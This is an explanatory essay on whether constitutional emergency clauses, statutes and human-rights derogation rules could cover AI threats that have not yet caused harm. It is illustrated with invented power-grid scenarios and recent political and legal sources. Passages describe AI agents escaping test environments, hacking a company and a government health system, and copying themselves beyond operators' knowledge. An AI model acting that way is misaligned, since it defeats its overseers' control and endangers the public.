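# National emergency powers and AI threats that have not yet caused damage

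## What an emergency declaration does, and which AI threats are in dispute

A state of emergency legally allows a government to use powers that ordinary law denies it when a specified kind of danger exists. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, reports that about 90 percent of national constitutions contain rules for one, and many legislatures have also passed emergency statutes. The drafters mostly had wars, uprisings and natural disasters in mind. Whether their rules also cover artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer question, and it is hardest to answer for dangers that researchers have forecast or shown in tests but that have not yet harmed anyone.

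On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". His words changed no law. Under the National Emergencies Act, a statute of 1976, only the president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), and the Senate held no vote after the speech. A subheading in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* had Sanders calling on Donald Trump to act, but in the passages quoted beneath it he asked Congress to act. (The "Mr. President" in one of them is the Senate's presiding officer, whom senators address that way by custom.)

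Sanders wanted ordinary legislation. In September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and to create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems until new safety rules exist. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month and had not advanced since. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described the speech as part of a political playbook for the 2028 elections and reported that Sanders would reintroduce the legislation in 2027.

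The phrase "national emergency" has a political use and a legal one. A politician who calls something a national emergency is claiming that it deserves priority, and anyone may make or reject that claim, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did in a reply to Sanders. In law, a declaration is a formal act by an authorised office-holder that makes particular powers available. Either can happen without the other. Had the president declared an AI emergency that afternoon, he would have gained only powers that Congress had already written into statute, and he could have banned superintelligence only if one of those statutes allowed it.

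### What a declaration changes

An emergency clause is the part of a constitution that allows exceptional powers in a stated kind of danger. Bjørnskov and Voigt, who compared 351 current and defunct constitutions, argue that every such clause has to settle six matters, at least by implication: the conditions for an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that the government's measures are legal, who uses the powers, and what the powers are. Most of the argument about AI is about the first of these, the trigger. People care how broad the trigger is because of the other five.

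In 2017, 129 of the 159 countries with an emergency clause gave the head of state the right to declare an emergency. Around a tenth gave it to the whole cabinet. Of the clauses, 56 percent required another body to approve the declaration, most often the first or only chamber of the legislature. Legislators voting on a flood or an invasion can look at the same facts as everyone else, but if an AI danger exists only in a forecast or a laboratory report, they would be voting on an expert judgement, possibly one based on classified or commercial information.

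Emergency powers vary widely. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-making, describes a common core of powers that let a government limit or suspend certain rights, set aside some checks on the executive, and even delay elections. Of the 172 countries that Bjørnskov and Voigt counted in 2017, 118 had constitutions that allow rights to be suspended. Most emergency clauses let the executive restrict movement, assembly and strikes and censor the press. Often they also let police search homes without a warrant and let the government use soldiers inside the country. Many let the head of state issue decrees. The most extreme clauses grant "all powers necessary" or exempt officials from legal liability for what they do under martial law.

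Not all emergency powers would help against an AI system. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) examines 40 European constitutions and finds ten that list the rights a government may restrict in at least some kinds of emergency. Those lists most often include the rights to the home, free movement, private correspondence and public assembly, while fewer include the right to property. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous computation would need to enter a data centre, order a company to stop work and perhaps seize its machines, and the right to property is the most direct obstacle to those steps.

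Countries differ most sharply in how long they let an emergency last. The Roman Republic let its emergencies lapse after six months. South Africa allows 21 days, after which the National Assembly may extend the emergency by up to three months at a time. Israel has been under a continuous state of emergency since 1948, because the founding ordinance limited each emergency regulation to three months but set no limit on the emergency itself. In 2017, about 36 percent of constitutions set a fixed period and required the legislature to approve any extension. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a stricter rule, a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which continuing an emergency requires a larger parliamentary majority the longer it lasts, so that an ever smaller minority can end it.

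In the United States, the president can declare an emergency alone, and Congress has difficulty ending it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let a simple majority in both houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. An expert quoted in Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024) describes the system since then as "easy to declare and hard to stop". An AI emergency would make this problem worse. The end of a flood or war is easier to recognize, whereas nobody has said what event would show that a forecast AI danger had passed.

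Governments regularly use these powers. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments did so over COVID-19. Governments can also act quickly without a declaration. All 28 states in a study by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, took emergency measures during the pandemic, but 14 of them did not declare an emergency, according to Agence Europe's *Venice Commission assesses measures taken by EU Member States*.

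### Constitution, statute and treaty

Emergency law sits at three levels, and an AI threat might meet the test at one and fail it at another.

A constitution sets the outer limit on emergency powers. Its emergency clause, if it has one, states what the government may do that the constitution otherwise forbids. Only a constitutional amendment, by the legislature or the people, can widen that limit.

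A statute is easier to pass and change than a constitutional provision, and it usually contains the detailed rules. France has two emergency regimes in its constitution, the president's exceptional powers and the state of siege, but the state of emergency that governments declared in 2005 and 2015 comes from an Act of 1955, and Parliament added a separate health emergency in March 2020. Spain's constitution names three emergency regimes, but an organic law sets out the circumstances that trigger them. In the United States, a presidential declaration makes available more than 130 powers in various statutes, a figure that Protect Democracy takes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. These include powers to shut down communications facilities and to draw on defence stockpiles. Readers therefore can't infer much about what a government can do from a constitution that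 mentions emergencies briefly or not at all. Horváth found no emergency provisions in the constitutions of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Monaco, and only brief references in eleven others, including those of Italy, Denmark and Switzerland. He warns against concluding that lawmakers in these countries overlooked the matter.

Human-rights treaties, by contrast, bind a state to respect certain rights and give its government no powers. Some of them allow derogation, a temporary suspension of part of those obligations in an emergency. The main provisions are Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which both limit a derogation to what is "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The *Joint Opinion on the Draft Law Amending Certain Legislative Acts*, from the Venice Commission and the human-rights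 office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, applied that phrase to wartime Ukraine. Some rights, such as the protection against torture, allow no derogation. A government that ordered an AI company to switch off a model would need a power in its own law to do so. It would need to derogate only if the order restricted rights more than the treaty allows in normal times.

A search found no national constitution whose emergency clause mentions AI, though this is far from proof that none exists. Bjørnskov and Voigt use a database that sorts triggers into six kinds (war, internal security, disaster, general danger, economic emergency and threat to the constitutional system), so a clause that mentions AI could be recorded only as "general danger". Horváth read the texts themselves and sorted 66 emergency regimes into war, internal crisis and natural or industrial disaster,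 with some regimes covering more than one. His survey covers only Europe and excludes Britain, Russia and Turkey. If existing clauses cover AI, they most likely do so through general words that their drafters chose for other dangers.

### The AI dangers at issue

Much of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many of these systems can work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the system takes a long series of steps towards it, running programs and using websites without asking for approval each time.

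Cyberattack is the most familiar form of misuse. Breaking into a computer network means finding a flaw in its software, writing code that exploits the flaw, and then moving from machine to machine without being detected. This used to take skilled people a long time. An AI system that can do some or all of this work lets them attack more targets and makes attacks possible for less skilled people. The gravest cases would involve power, water, hospitals or banking. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that Sanders cited a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that November 2026 alone had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. This is one politician quoting another, without a definition of "AI-assisted", and the comparison covers the number of attacks, not the harm they did.

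Biological misuse would be rarer and could be far worse. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to choose a pathogen, obtain or make it, keep it alive and spread it, and people who have only read about the subject fail because of small practical mistakes at each step. The fear is that an AI system could explain what went wrong and what to try next, as a patient expert would, and so help people carry out attacks they could not manage today. Advice does not supply materials or manual skill, and people disagree about how much difference it makes. A contagious pathogen, once released, would also spread beyond the control of any later government order.

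Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. This can happen without a malicious user. Developers train modern systems by rewarding results rather than writing out their aims line by line, so a system may learn to get those results in ways that nobody wanted. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers could end up with copies running on machines its operators do not know about. The most extreme fear is human extinction. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports Sanders as saying that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of that at 10 to 20 percent within a few decades. That figure is one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports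 that shortly before Sanders's speech, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, announced a halt to development of its most advanced models over fears of losing control.

### Four stages of an AI threat

Emergency law may treat each of these dangers differently depending on how close it is to causing harm. The stages below follow a hypothetical example, an AI attack on a power grid.

| Stage | What exists | Invented example |
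|---|---|---|
| Forecast threat | A prediction or a theoretical argument, with no direct demonstration | A panel of researchers concludes that within two years AI agents will be able to shut down a regional power grid. |
| Dangerous capability shown in tests | A system that has done the dangerous thing under controlled conditions | Testers give an agent a replica of a grid's control system, and it shuts the replica down in an afternoon. |
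| Precursor incident | A real event outside the test, without serious damage | An agent escapes its test environment and logs in to a real grid operator's network. Engineers disconnect it before it changes anything. |
| Active damage | Death, injury, destruction or serious disruption that has happened or is under way | An agent cuts the power to a city for four days, and hospital patients die. |

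Few people would deny that a deadly blackout caused by AI could justify emergency measures, whatever they thought about the wording of a particular clause. The dispute is about threats indicated by forecasts, test results or precursor incidents. These threats are unrealised because none has caused active damage, and those that rest on a forecast alone are also speculative.

The stages record how much has happened, not how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. A careful forecast may be better evidence of danger than a minor escape that drew alarmed press coverage. A threat also doesn't have to pass through the stages in order. For example, a biological attack could go from a test result to mass death with no precursor incident in between.

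Sanders drew on evidence from several stages. Hinton's estimate is a forecast. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test and attacked a company that hosts AI models, was a precursor incident. Sanders did cite one case that is harder to classify. He said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's health care system, which the Australian prime minister had disclosed in September, and he called it the first known breach of a sovereign government by a rogue AI system. The breach was a precursor incident if the agent disrupted nothing, but it was active damage if the agent stopped hospitals from treating patients, and most of the objections to emergency action would then no longer apply. Sanders also cited recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email. These were clearly damage, but they count as AI damage only if an AI system, or somebody using one,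 caused them.

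## What national constitutions count as an emergency

In 2017, 159 of the 172 countries that Bjørnskov and Voigt counted had an emergency clause in their constitution. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* sorts the triggers for emergency powers into six categories by the kind of danger, but not by how close the danger has to be. A constitution that requires an actual war and one that accepts the danger of war would both fall under "war".

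A constitution's emergency clause may fail to cover an AI threat because its drafters had other dangers in mind or, just as importantly, because the threat has not yet caused damage. Seven constitutions illustrate the range of wording, though they are too few to show what is typical.

The power-grid example gives two test cases. In the attack case, the four-day blackout has happened and patients have died. In the laboratory case, a model has shut down only a replica of the grid.

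### Closed lists and open categories

Under Article 352 of India's constitution, the president may proclaim an emergency when "war or external aggression or armed rebellion" threatens the security of the country or part of it. Until 1979 the third ground was "internal disturbance", which Indira Gandhi's government relied on for the Emergency of 1975 to 1977. Parliament then replaced it with "armed rebellion" in the Forty-fourth Amendment. *Emergency Provisions*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, reproduces the article and its amendment history.

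Government lawyers could plausibly have called a four-day blackout an internal disturbance. Under the present text, they would have to show who was behind it. If a foreign state directed the agent, "external aggression" might fit, since Article 352 doesn't require the aggressor to use conventional weapons. If a domestic group directed it, the lawyers would have to argue that people who attack with software are "armed". If the agent had escaped its operators' control and nobody directed it, there would be no aggressor and no rebels, even if many people had died.

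India has a separate clause for financial emergencies, Article 360, which applies when the country's "financial stability or credit" is under threat. An AI attack on the banks might qualify, regardless of who was behind it. But the powers the clause grants mostly concern public spending, so they would do little to stop an attack.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has an even narrower trigger for its gravest emergency, the state of defence. Article 115a requires that the federal territory be "under attack by armed force or imminently threatened with such an attack", in the official English translation. According to *Das Notstandsrecht im Lichte des Krieges in der Ukraine* (2023), in which the German parliament's research service reviewed the legal commentary, the attack must also be severe enough to destabilise the state and endanger its existence.

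A hostile state could in theory do that much harm with software. *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), by the same service, discusses cyberattacks under the United Nations Charter, which permits self-defence against an "armed attack". A cyberattack meets that test only if its scale and effects match those of a conventional attack, which means causing considerable injury and damage to property and destroying critical infrastructure. Even advanced, sustained hacking campaigns normally fall short. The Charter's test does not formally apply to Article 115a, but the two provisions use similar wording. A blackout in one city would probably meet neither test.

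The Basic Law also has a clause, Article 91, that names no cause. It applies when there is "imminent danger to the existence or free democratic basic order" of the federation or of one of its states, the Länder. An uncontrolled AI system could pose such a danger. But officials would gain little from the clause, because it mainly lets them move police between Länder and put them under federal orders. If the police can't cope, Article 87a lets soldiers help, but only to protect civilian property and fight "organised armed insurgents". Article 35 lets a Land call for outside police and soldiers after a natural disaster or a grave accident, and may be the most practical provision for a city without power.

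Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution allows the president to take exceptional powers when there is a "serious and immediate threat" to the institutions of the Republic, the independence of the nation, its territory or its ability to keep its international commitments. The article does not specify the cause of the threat, which could be a foreign army, a group of generals or a computer program. It has been used only once, by Charles de Gaulle in 1961, after generals seized power in Algiers.

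Section 37 of South Africa's constitution combines a list with an open category. It applies when the life of the nation is threatened by "war, invasion, general insurrection, disorder ...". Lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. That reading narrows this list less than most, because a war and a flood have little in common except their effect on the population. An AI attack with a comparable effect would fit, and the government wouldn't need to find a human culprit. It would be harder to show that the attack was large enough, since four days without power in one city is a disaster for that city but may not threaten the life of the nation.

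South Korea's constitution provides emergency powers in two articles. Article 76 lets the president take economic and financial measures, and issue orders with the force of law to support them, in a time of "internal turmoil, external menace, natural calamity or a grave financial or economic crisis". Article 77 provides for martial law in "war, armed conflict or similar national emergency". The word "similar" suggests that other emergencies must resemble war or armed conflict, and the article also requires a need for soldiers, whether for a military purpose or to keep public order. A rogue AI agent would be much easier to fit under Article 76. The powers in that article are also more useful, because an order to an AI company to stop work could count as an economic measure.

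The United States constitution has no general emergency clause. Its provisions for particular dangers concern violence between people. Congress may call out the militia to "suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions", and the government may suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, only "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion". The federal government would have to look in statutes for emergency powers over an AI company.

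### How close the danger has to be

Article I, section 10 of the US Constitution contains an early and exact test for imminent danger. It forbids states to wage war without the consent of Congress "unless actually invaded, or in such imminent Danger as will not admit of delay". A state may therefore act before an invasion, but only if waiting for Congress would mean acting too late. The habeas corpus clause has no such exception, so the government may hold people without court review only once a rebellion or invasion exists.

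A governor couldn't do much with section 10 in either test case. It allows a state to keep troops and fight, but a laboratory that has published a worrying result is not an invader. The timing requirement would not be satisfied either, because Congress has time to meet if a model can attack a grid but nobody has tried to use it that way.

India's constitution allows earlier action. The president may proclaim an emergency "before the actual occurrence of war or of any such aggression or rebellion" if satisfied that there is "imminent danger thereof". *Part XVIII*, a page on the drafting history of the Indian constitution, shows that an earlier draft also allowed a proclamation before the actual occurrence of war or "domestic violence", which here means violence inside the country. When Parliament rewrote Article 352 after the Emergency, it narrowed the kinds of danger that qualify but kept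 the option to act early.

Parliament also added procedural checks. The president now needs the cabinet's decision in writing. Both houses must approve the proclamation within a month, by a majority of all their members and two-thirds of those voting, and must approve it again every six months for it to continue. The lower house can end the emergency at any time, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting on the question. Members would have to be persuaded that a war or rebellion was about to begin. A laboratory report showing that a model can shut down a power grid could hardly do that alone, because it would not identify an attacker or a date.

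In South Africa and France, the clauses look open to early action until one reads to the end. The life of the South African nation need only be "threatened", and a government could make that argument from a laboratory result if the danger were grave enough. But section 37 has a further condition, that the declaration be necessary "to restore peace and order". A government can restore only what people have already lost. On an ordinary reading, then, the country must already be in some disorder, and a test on a replica grid disturbs nobody's peace. (A determined government might point to panic after the result became public, in which case the panic would be the emergency and the AI system only its cause.)

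In France, the extra condition for using Article 16 is that "the proper functioning of the constitutional public authorities is interrupted". The interruption must be under way, not just expected. Many real disasters would not meet this condition. A blackout in Lyon would leave the president, the government and Parliament at work in Paris, so Article 16 would not apply. An attack that shut down the capital's communications might meet the condition.

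South Korea's two articles contain the words "in time of", so the turmoil, menace or war must already exist. An "external menace" can exist before it causes damage, so that term could cover some threats that have not yet done harm. To use Article 76, the president must also show that the matter is urgent and there is no time to wait for the National Assembly to convene. That would be hard to claim about a laboratory result that the developers have had for weeks.

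### Germany's state of tension

Germany has planned more than the others for the period before an attack. In 1968 the West German parliament added emergency provisions with several levels to the Basic Law. The highest level is the state of defence. Below it is the state of tension in Article 80a, which lets the country prepare while it is still at peace.

Germany's state of tension (*Spannungsfall*) activates laws that already exist. Lawyers call them *Schubladengesetze*, "drawer laws", because they are formally in force but have no effect on citizens until parliament activates them. *Spannungsfall und Sicherstellungsgesetze* (2024), a short briefing by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, lists some of these laws, which cover labour, transport, the economy, civil protection, fuel and the electricity supply, among other areas. The Bundestag, the lower house, can activate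 them by finding that a state of tension exists, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast. It can also approve the use of particular provisions without declaring a state of tension, usually by a simple majority, and so activate only what the situation requires. In either case, it can later demand that the government withdraw the measures.

Article 80a does not define "tension". The drafters left the term undefined to give parliament flexibility in a crisis, and the required two-thirds majority is meant to make up for the vagueness. The legal scholar Klaus Stern wrote in 1980 that the necessary degree of threat cannot be defined in advance, only decided by parliament. The courts would probably review that decision for little beyond abuse.

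Legal commentators have nonetheless tried to limit the term by setting probability thresholds. For a state of defence before any attack has occurred, they require a probability "bordering on certainty" that an armed attack is coming. For a state of tension, they require a serious international conflict with a "considerable" probability of an armed attack. The danger throughout the Cold War doesn't count, because it was only latent.

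For decades during the Cold War, Soviet forces could have attacked West Germany at any time, everybody knew it, and the two sides were openly hostile. If that was a latent danger, then so is a model found in laboratory tests to be capable of attacking a grid, if no hostile state is preparing to use it. On the commentators' view, a test result alone would not be enough. There would also need to be something else, such as intelligence that a foreign government had obtained the model during a confrontation with Germany.

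Parliament might take a wider view, since the scholars' definitions do not bind it, according to the 2024 briefing. The briefing says that whether cyberattacks or hybrid warfare (hostile acts that stay below open war) amount to a state of tension depends on the circumstances. It also says that, given terrorism and large-scale cross-border crime, considering only a military confrontation between states would be too narrow. This is hard to reconcile with the commentators' demand for a probable armed attack, and neither document mentions AI systems that act on their own. A two-thirds majority could still make a strained argument that an AI danger is a state of tension.

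Nobody knows whether the argument would succeed. As of February 2023, Germany had never declared a state of defence or a state of tension or used the quieter route, and no constitutional court had ruled on any of them. Parliament would also gain only limited help from the drawer laws, which were written to keep supplies and transport running in a war. They could help Germany prepare for an attack or ration electricity after one, but they are less obviously suited to making a company switch off a model.

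### The words the Philippines removed

The Philippine constitutions of 1935 and 1973 allowed martial law before a rebellion began. The head of the executive could impose it in case of invasion, insurrection or rebellion, "or imminent danger thereof". Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972 and ruled until an uprising drove him out in 1986. The 1987 constitution dropped insurrection and imminent danger as grounds, and allows martial law only "in case of invasion or rebellion, when the public safety requires it".

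Christian Monsod, a member of the commission that drafted the 1987 text, told a Senate hearing that the phrase was "intentionally removed", according to GMA News' *1987 Constitution framers give opposing views on basis of Martial Law*. He called the phrase "unnecessary in the case of invasion and dangerous in the case of rebellion". He said the country had learned by 1987 from fourteen years in which an "unchecked president" abused martial law.

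Monsod's distinction makes sense because the dangers differ in how easily the public can verify them. Everyone can see a foreign army cross the border, and the government can declare martial law that day. The only evidence of a rebellion that has not started is in intelligence reports, which the president interprets, and the alleged rebels are often the president's opponents. The public cannot tell a real plot from an invented one. An AI threat known only from classified tests raises the same problem of evidence, although the people under suspicion would usually be a company's engineers rather than a political movement.

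Other Filipinos have wanted the words "imminent danger" restored. Juan Ponce Enrile was Marcos's defence minister in 1972, and by 2023 he was chief legal counsel to Marcos's son, who was then president. *Padilla agrees with Enrile on easing martial law safeguard in Constitution* (2023) reports that he told a Senate hearing in March 2023 that the power existed so that the state could "immediately prepare so that no blood would be shed". The committee's chairman, Senator Robin Padilla, agreed. According to *Restore ‘imminent danger’ as constitutional ground to declare martial law*, Enrile blamed Corazon Aquino, the president in 1986, for the deletion. Filipinos have reason to be wary of Enrile's advice given his history, but his argument can be judged separately. If a government has to wait for a rebellion to begin, some people will die who might have lived. At the hearing that GMA News covered,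 a second member of the commission that drafted the constitution also disagreed with Monsod.

An earlier proposal to restore the phrase, which the Philippine news site Bulatlat compared with the older charters, would have allowed martial law in case of "invasion or rebellion or imminent danger thereof". In 2006 the lawyers' group Codal attacked a draft constitution associated with President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo for adding insurrection, or the imminent danger of it, as a ground for martial law. *Lawyers warn of deletion of martial law safeguards in draft Charter* (2006) reports that Codal member Neri Colmenares said the peaceful uprisings of 1986 and 2001 could have justified martial law under that wording. The critics objected both that martial law could begin earlier and that the draft dropped the president's duty to report to the legislature within 48 hours.

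The drafters of the Philippine constitution deleted the reference to imminent danger, so a Philippine government can't easily argue that they assumed imminent danger would count as an emergency. A government can make that argument where the constitution has never mentioned imminent danger.

They did not, however, remove every power to act early. Under the same section, the president may call out the armed forces "to prevent or suppress lawless violence, invasion or rebellion". The president can therefore send soldiers to a power station before an attack, but cannot yet declare martial law. Elsewhere, the 1987 constitution refers to a "national emergency" without defining it. During such an emergency, Congress may give the president extra powers for a limited period, and the state may temporarily take over private utilities and businesses that affect the public interest. These provisions might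 matter more to an AI company than martial law would. But they apply "in times of" emergency, so a government would still have to argue that a laboratory finding had already created one.

### The clauses applied to the two cases

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. A court or a determined government might reach a different one.

| Clause | Decisive words | AI attack blacks out a city | Laboratory finding |
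|---|---|---|---|
| India, Art. 352 | "war or external aggression or armed rebellion", or "imminent danger thereof" | Fits only if a foreign aggressor or armed rebels are behind it | The clause allows early action, but no war or rebellion is in prospect |
| Germany, Art. 115a (state of defence) | "attack by armed force", or "imminently threatened" | Kind probably fails, unless the damage matches that of a military attack | Kind and timing fail |
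| Germany, Art. 80a (state of tension) | No definition | Possible during a serious conflict with another state | Fails on the commentators' view, though parliament has latitude |
| Germany, Art. 91 (internal emergency) | "imminent danger to the existence or free democratic basic order" | Any cause will do, but one city's blackout is probably too small | Timing fails |
| France, Art. 16 | "serious and immediate threat", and public authorities "interrupted" | Fits only if the attack stops the state's institutions from working | Timing fails |
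| South Africa, s. 37 | "other public emergency", and necessary "to restore peace and order" | Fits if the attack threatens the life of the nation and causes disorder | Kind may fit; timing fails |
| South Korea, Art. 76 (economic orders) | "internal turmoil, external menace, natural calamity" or economic crisis | Probably fits if the Assembly can't meet in time | Timing fails |
| South Korea, Art. 77 (martial law) | "war, armed conflict or similar national emergency" | Doubtful without fighting or a need for troops | Kind and timing fail |
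| United States, Art. I, s. 10 | "actually invaded", or danger that "will not admit of delay" | Fits only if the attack counts as an invasion, and then only lets a state fight | Kind and timing fail |
| Philippines, Art. VII, s. 18 (martial law) | "invasion or rebellion" | Fits only if invaders or rebels are behind it | Kind and timing fail |

Under each of these clauses, the laboratory finding either does not qualify as an emergency or barely qualifies. Even the attack, with its four days of blackout and several deaths, doesn't clearly qualify under any of them without further facts.

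Constitutions tend to be permissive about either the cause of an emergency or its timing, but not both. India allows a proclamation before anything has happened, but only for war, aggression and armed rebellion. France and South Africa accept almost any cause, but France requires that institutions have stopped working, and South Africa requires that peace and order need restoring. Clauses that are permissive about both cause and timing grant only small powers. Germany's Article 91, for example, covers an imminent danger from any source but mostly allows police to be redeployed. With so few constitutions, this pattern could be chance, but it would also make sense if drafters worried about both emergencies and governments abusing their powers.

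Small changes to the facts would alter several entries. If a hostile government stole the model from the laboratory and intelligence officers learned of a plan to use it within days, India's clause might apply at once, and Germany's parliament would have a much better case for declaring a state of tension. If the model instead escaped by itself and entered a real grid operator's network, the Indian and Philippine clauses would still not apply, because their drafters wrote them for human enemies. Yet the escape is arguably more alarming than the theft, since nobody could negotiate with the model or deter it.

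## How courts and treaty bodies read "actual or imminent" danger

A constitution's wording only partly determines when emergency powers apply, because judges interpret it. The leading rulings concern terrorism, coups and street protests. Much of the most detailed reasoning comes from human-rights law, where a government that has derogated from a treaty may have to convince an international body that an emergency existed.

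Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows derogation "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a very similar test, because the drafters of Article 15 worked from an early version of it. Neither article specifies whether the emergency must already have begun. The phrase "actual or imminent" comes from later interpreters, and not all of them use it.

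The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), written by the court's registry, lists three conditions for derogating from the Convention. There must be a war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation, the measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they must not conflict with the state's other duties under international law. The court considers these conditions only if the measure would otherwise breach the Convention. When a Romanian challenged his country's COVID-19 lockdown, the court held that the right to liberty, the only right he relied on, did not apply, so it did not examine the emergency.

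### The definition and the four conditions

The court first defined a public emergency in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961). Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), for five months in 1957 without trial. This would have breached his right to liberty without Ireland's derogation, which the judges accepted. They described a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. Because "affects" is in the present tense, a literal reading would exclude a danger that nobody has yet suffered from. The judges did not have to decide whether to read the definition literally, because the IRA was already carrying out attacks.

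The *Greek Case* of 1969 dealt with a government that claimed to have acted just in time. A group of colonels had seized power in Athens in 1967 and suspended various rights, saying that they were forestalling a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the court did, set four conditions for a public emergency:

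1. It must be actual or imminent.
2. Its effects must involve the whole nation.
3. It must threaten the continuance of the organised life of the community.
4. It must be exceptional, in that the normal measures the Convention permits for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The first condition covers "imminent" danger, so a government can act before the harm occurs. The colonels could not rely on this because the Commission found on the evidence that there had been no emergency.

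Later cases loosened some of the conditions. The court accepted that a crisis in one region can threaten the life of the nation, as in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey. An emergency can also last for many years. That would help a government facing an AI danger with no obvious end, though the longer the emergency lasts, the harder it may be to show that its measures are still proportionate.

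### A threat that had not reached Britain

The most useful ruling for a government that wants to act early is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government made a derogation order so that it could detain foreigners it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture or other ill-treatment in their own countries. Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain, and the home secretary had told Parliament that October that no immediate intelligence pointed to a specific threat. The government detained sixteen people under the scheme, and eleven of them took their case to the European court.

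British judges had already examined the emergency three times. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that can hear secret evidence, found that the public evidence was enough to show an emergency and that the secret evidence confirmed it. The Court of Appeal upheld that finding, and in 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld it by eight votes to one.

Lord Hope, one of the eight, distinguished two emergencies. The first was the threat itself, which he thought already existed because there were people in Britain with the will and the capability to mount devastating attacks. The second would be an imminent attack, and Britain had not reached that stage. He added that it might never be possible to identify such a stage, because the attacks were likely to come without warning.

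Lord Hoffmann dissented. He accepted that there was credible evidence of a threat of serious attacks but denied that such attacks would threaten the life of the nation, which he understood as its institutions of government and its existence as a civil community. He wrote that the real threat "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

The detainees argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the emergency had been neither actual nor imminent. The court's Grand Chamber disagreed. It held that the authorities could reasonably fear an imminent attack, since terrorists might strike without warning at any time, and that a state did not have "to wait for disaster to strike" to meet the requirement of imminence.

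In everyday speech, an imminent attack is one that will happen soon. The Grand Chamber reads the word more broadly, so that an attack can be imminent for years as long as it could come on any day without notice. Lord Hope had used the everyday sense and concluded that the attacks were not imminent, although he too accepted that there was an emergency. An AI danger of uncertain date might therefore count as imminent on the Grand Chamber's reading but not on Lord Hope's.

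The judges also deferred heavily to the British authorities. They allow governments a "margin of appreciation", or room for judgement, in deciding whether an emergency exists, because national authorities are closer to events. Britain was the only state in the Convention system to derogate over al-Qaeda, although others had received threats. The judges called this "striking" but accepted that each government could make its own assessment. They also gave significant weight to the views of the national courts, which had seen more of the evidence.

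The judges assessed the threat mainly on the facts known when Britain derogated, but they also considered later events, noting that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be very real. A government that prevented an AI disaster would have no such confirmation. It would have to rely on the evidence it had at the time, which might look weak in retrospect.

Britain still lost the case, because of how it had used its emergency powers. The House of Lords had found that the detention scheme did not rationally address the threat, because it covered only foreigners, although many of the suspects were British, and left the detainees free to go abroad and plot there. The Grand Chamber agreed that the scheme was disproportionate and discriminatory, and found that Britain had violated the right to liberty of nine of the eleven. It awarded them much less compensation than usual, partly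 because the government had a duty to protect the population and had devised the scheme in good faith, according to the explanation quoted in ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009).

### "Apprehension of potential danger"

The main official guidance on derogations under the International Covenant is *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), from the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant. The committee's general comments carry weight with courts but do not bind them. General Comment 29 allows a derogation only if a public emergency threatens the life of the nation and the state has officially proclaimed an emergency. The comment does not use the phrase "actual or imminent".

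The committee is sceptical about most emergencies short of war. "Not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies", it warns, and even an armed conflict counts only if it threatens the life of the nation. It concludes that ordinary restrictions on movement or assembly will generally be enough to deal with natural catastrophes, violent mass demonstrations and major industrial accidents. An accident with an AI system would arguably resemble an industrial accident more than a war. The committee also wants an "objective assessment of the actual situation", which a government relying only on forecasts would struggle to provide.

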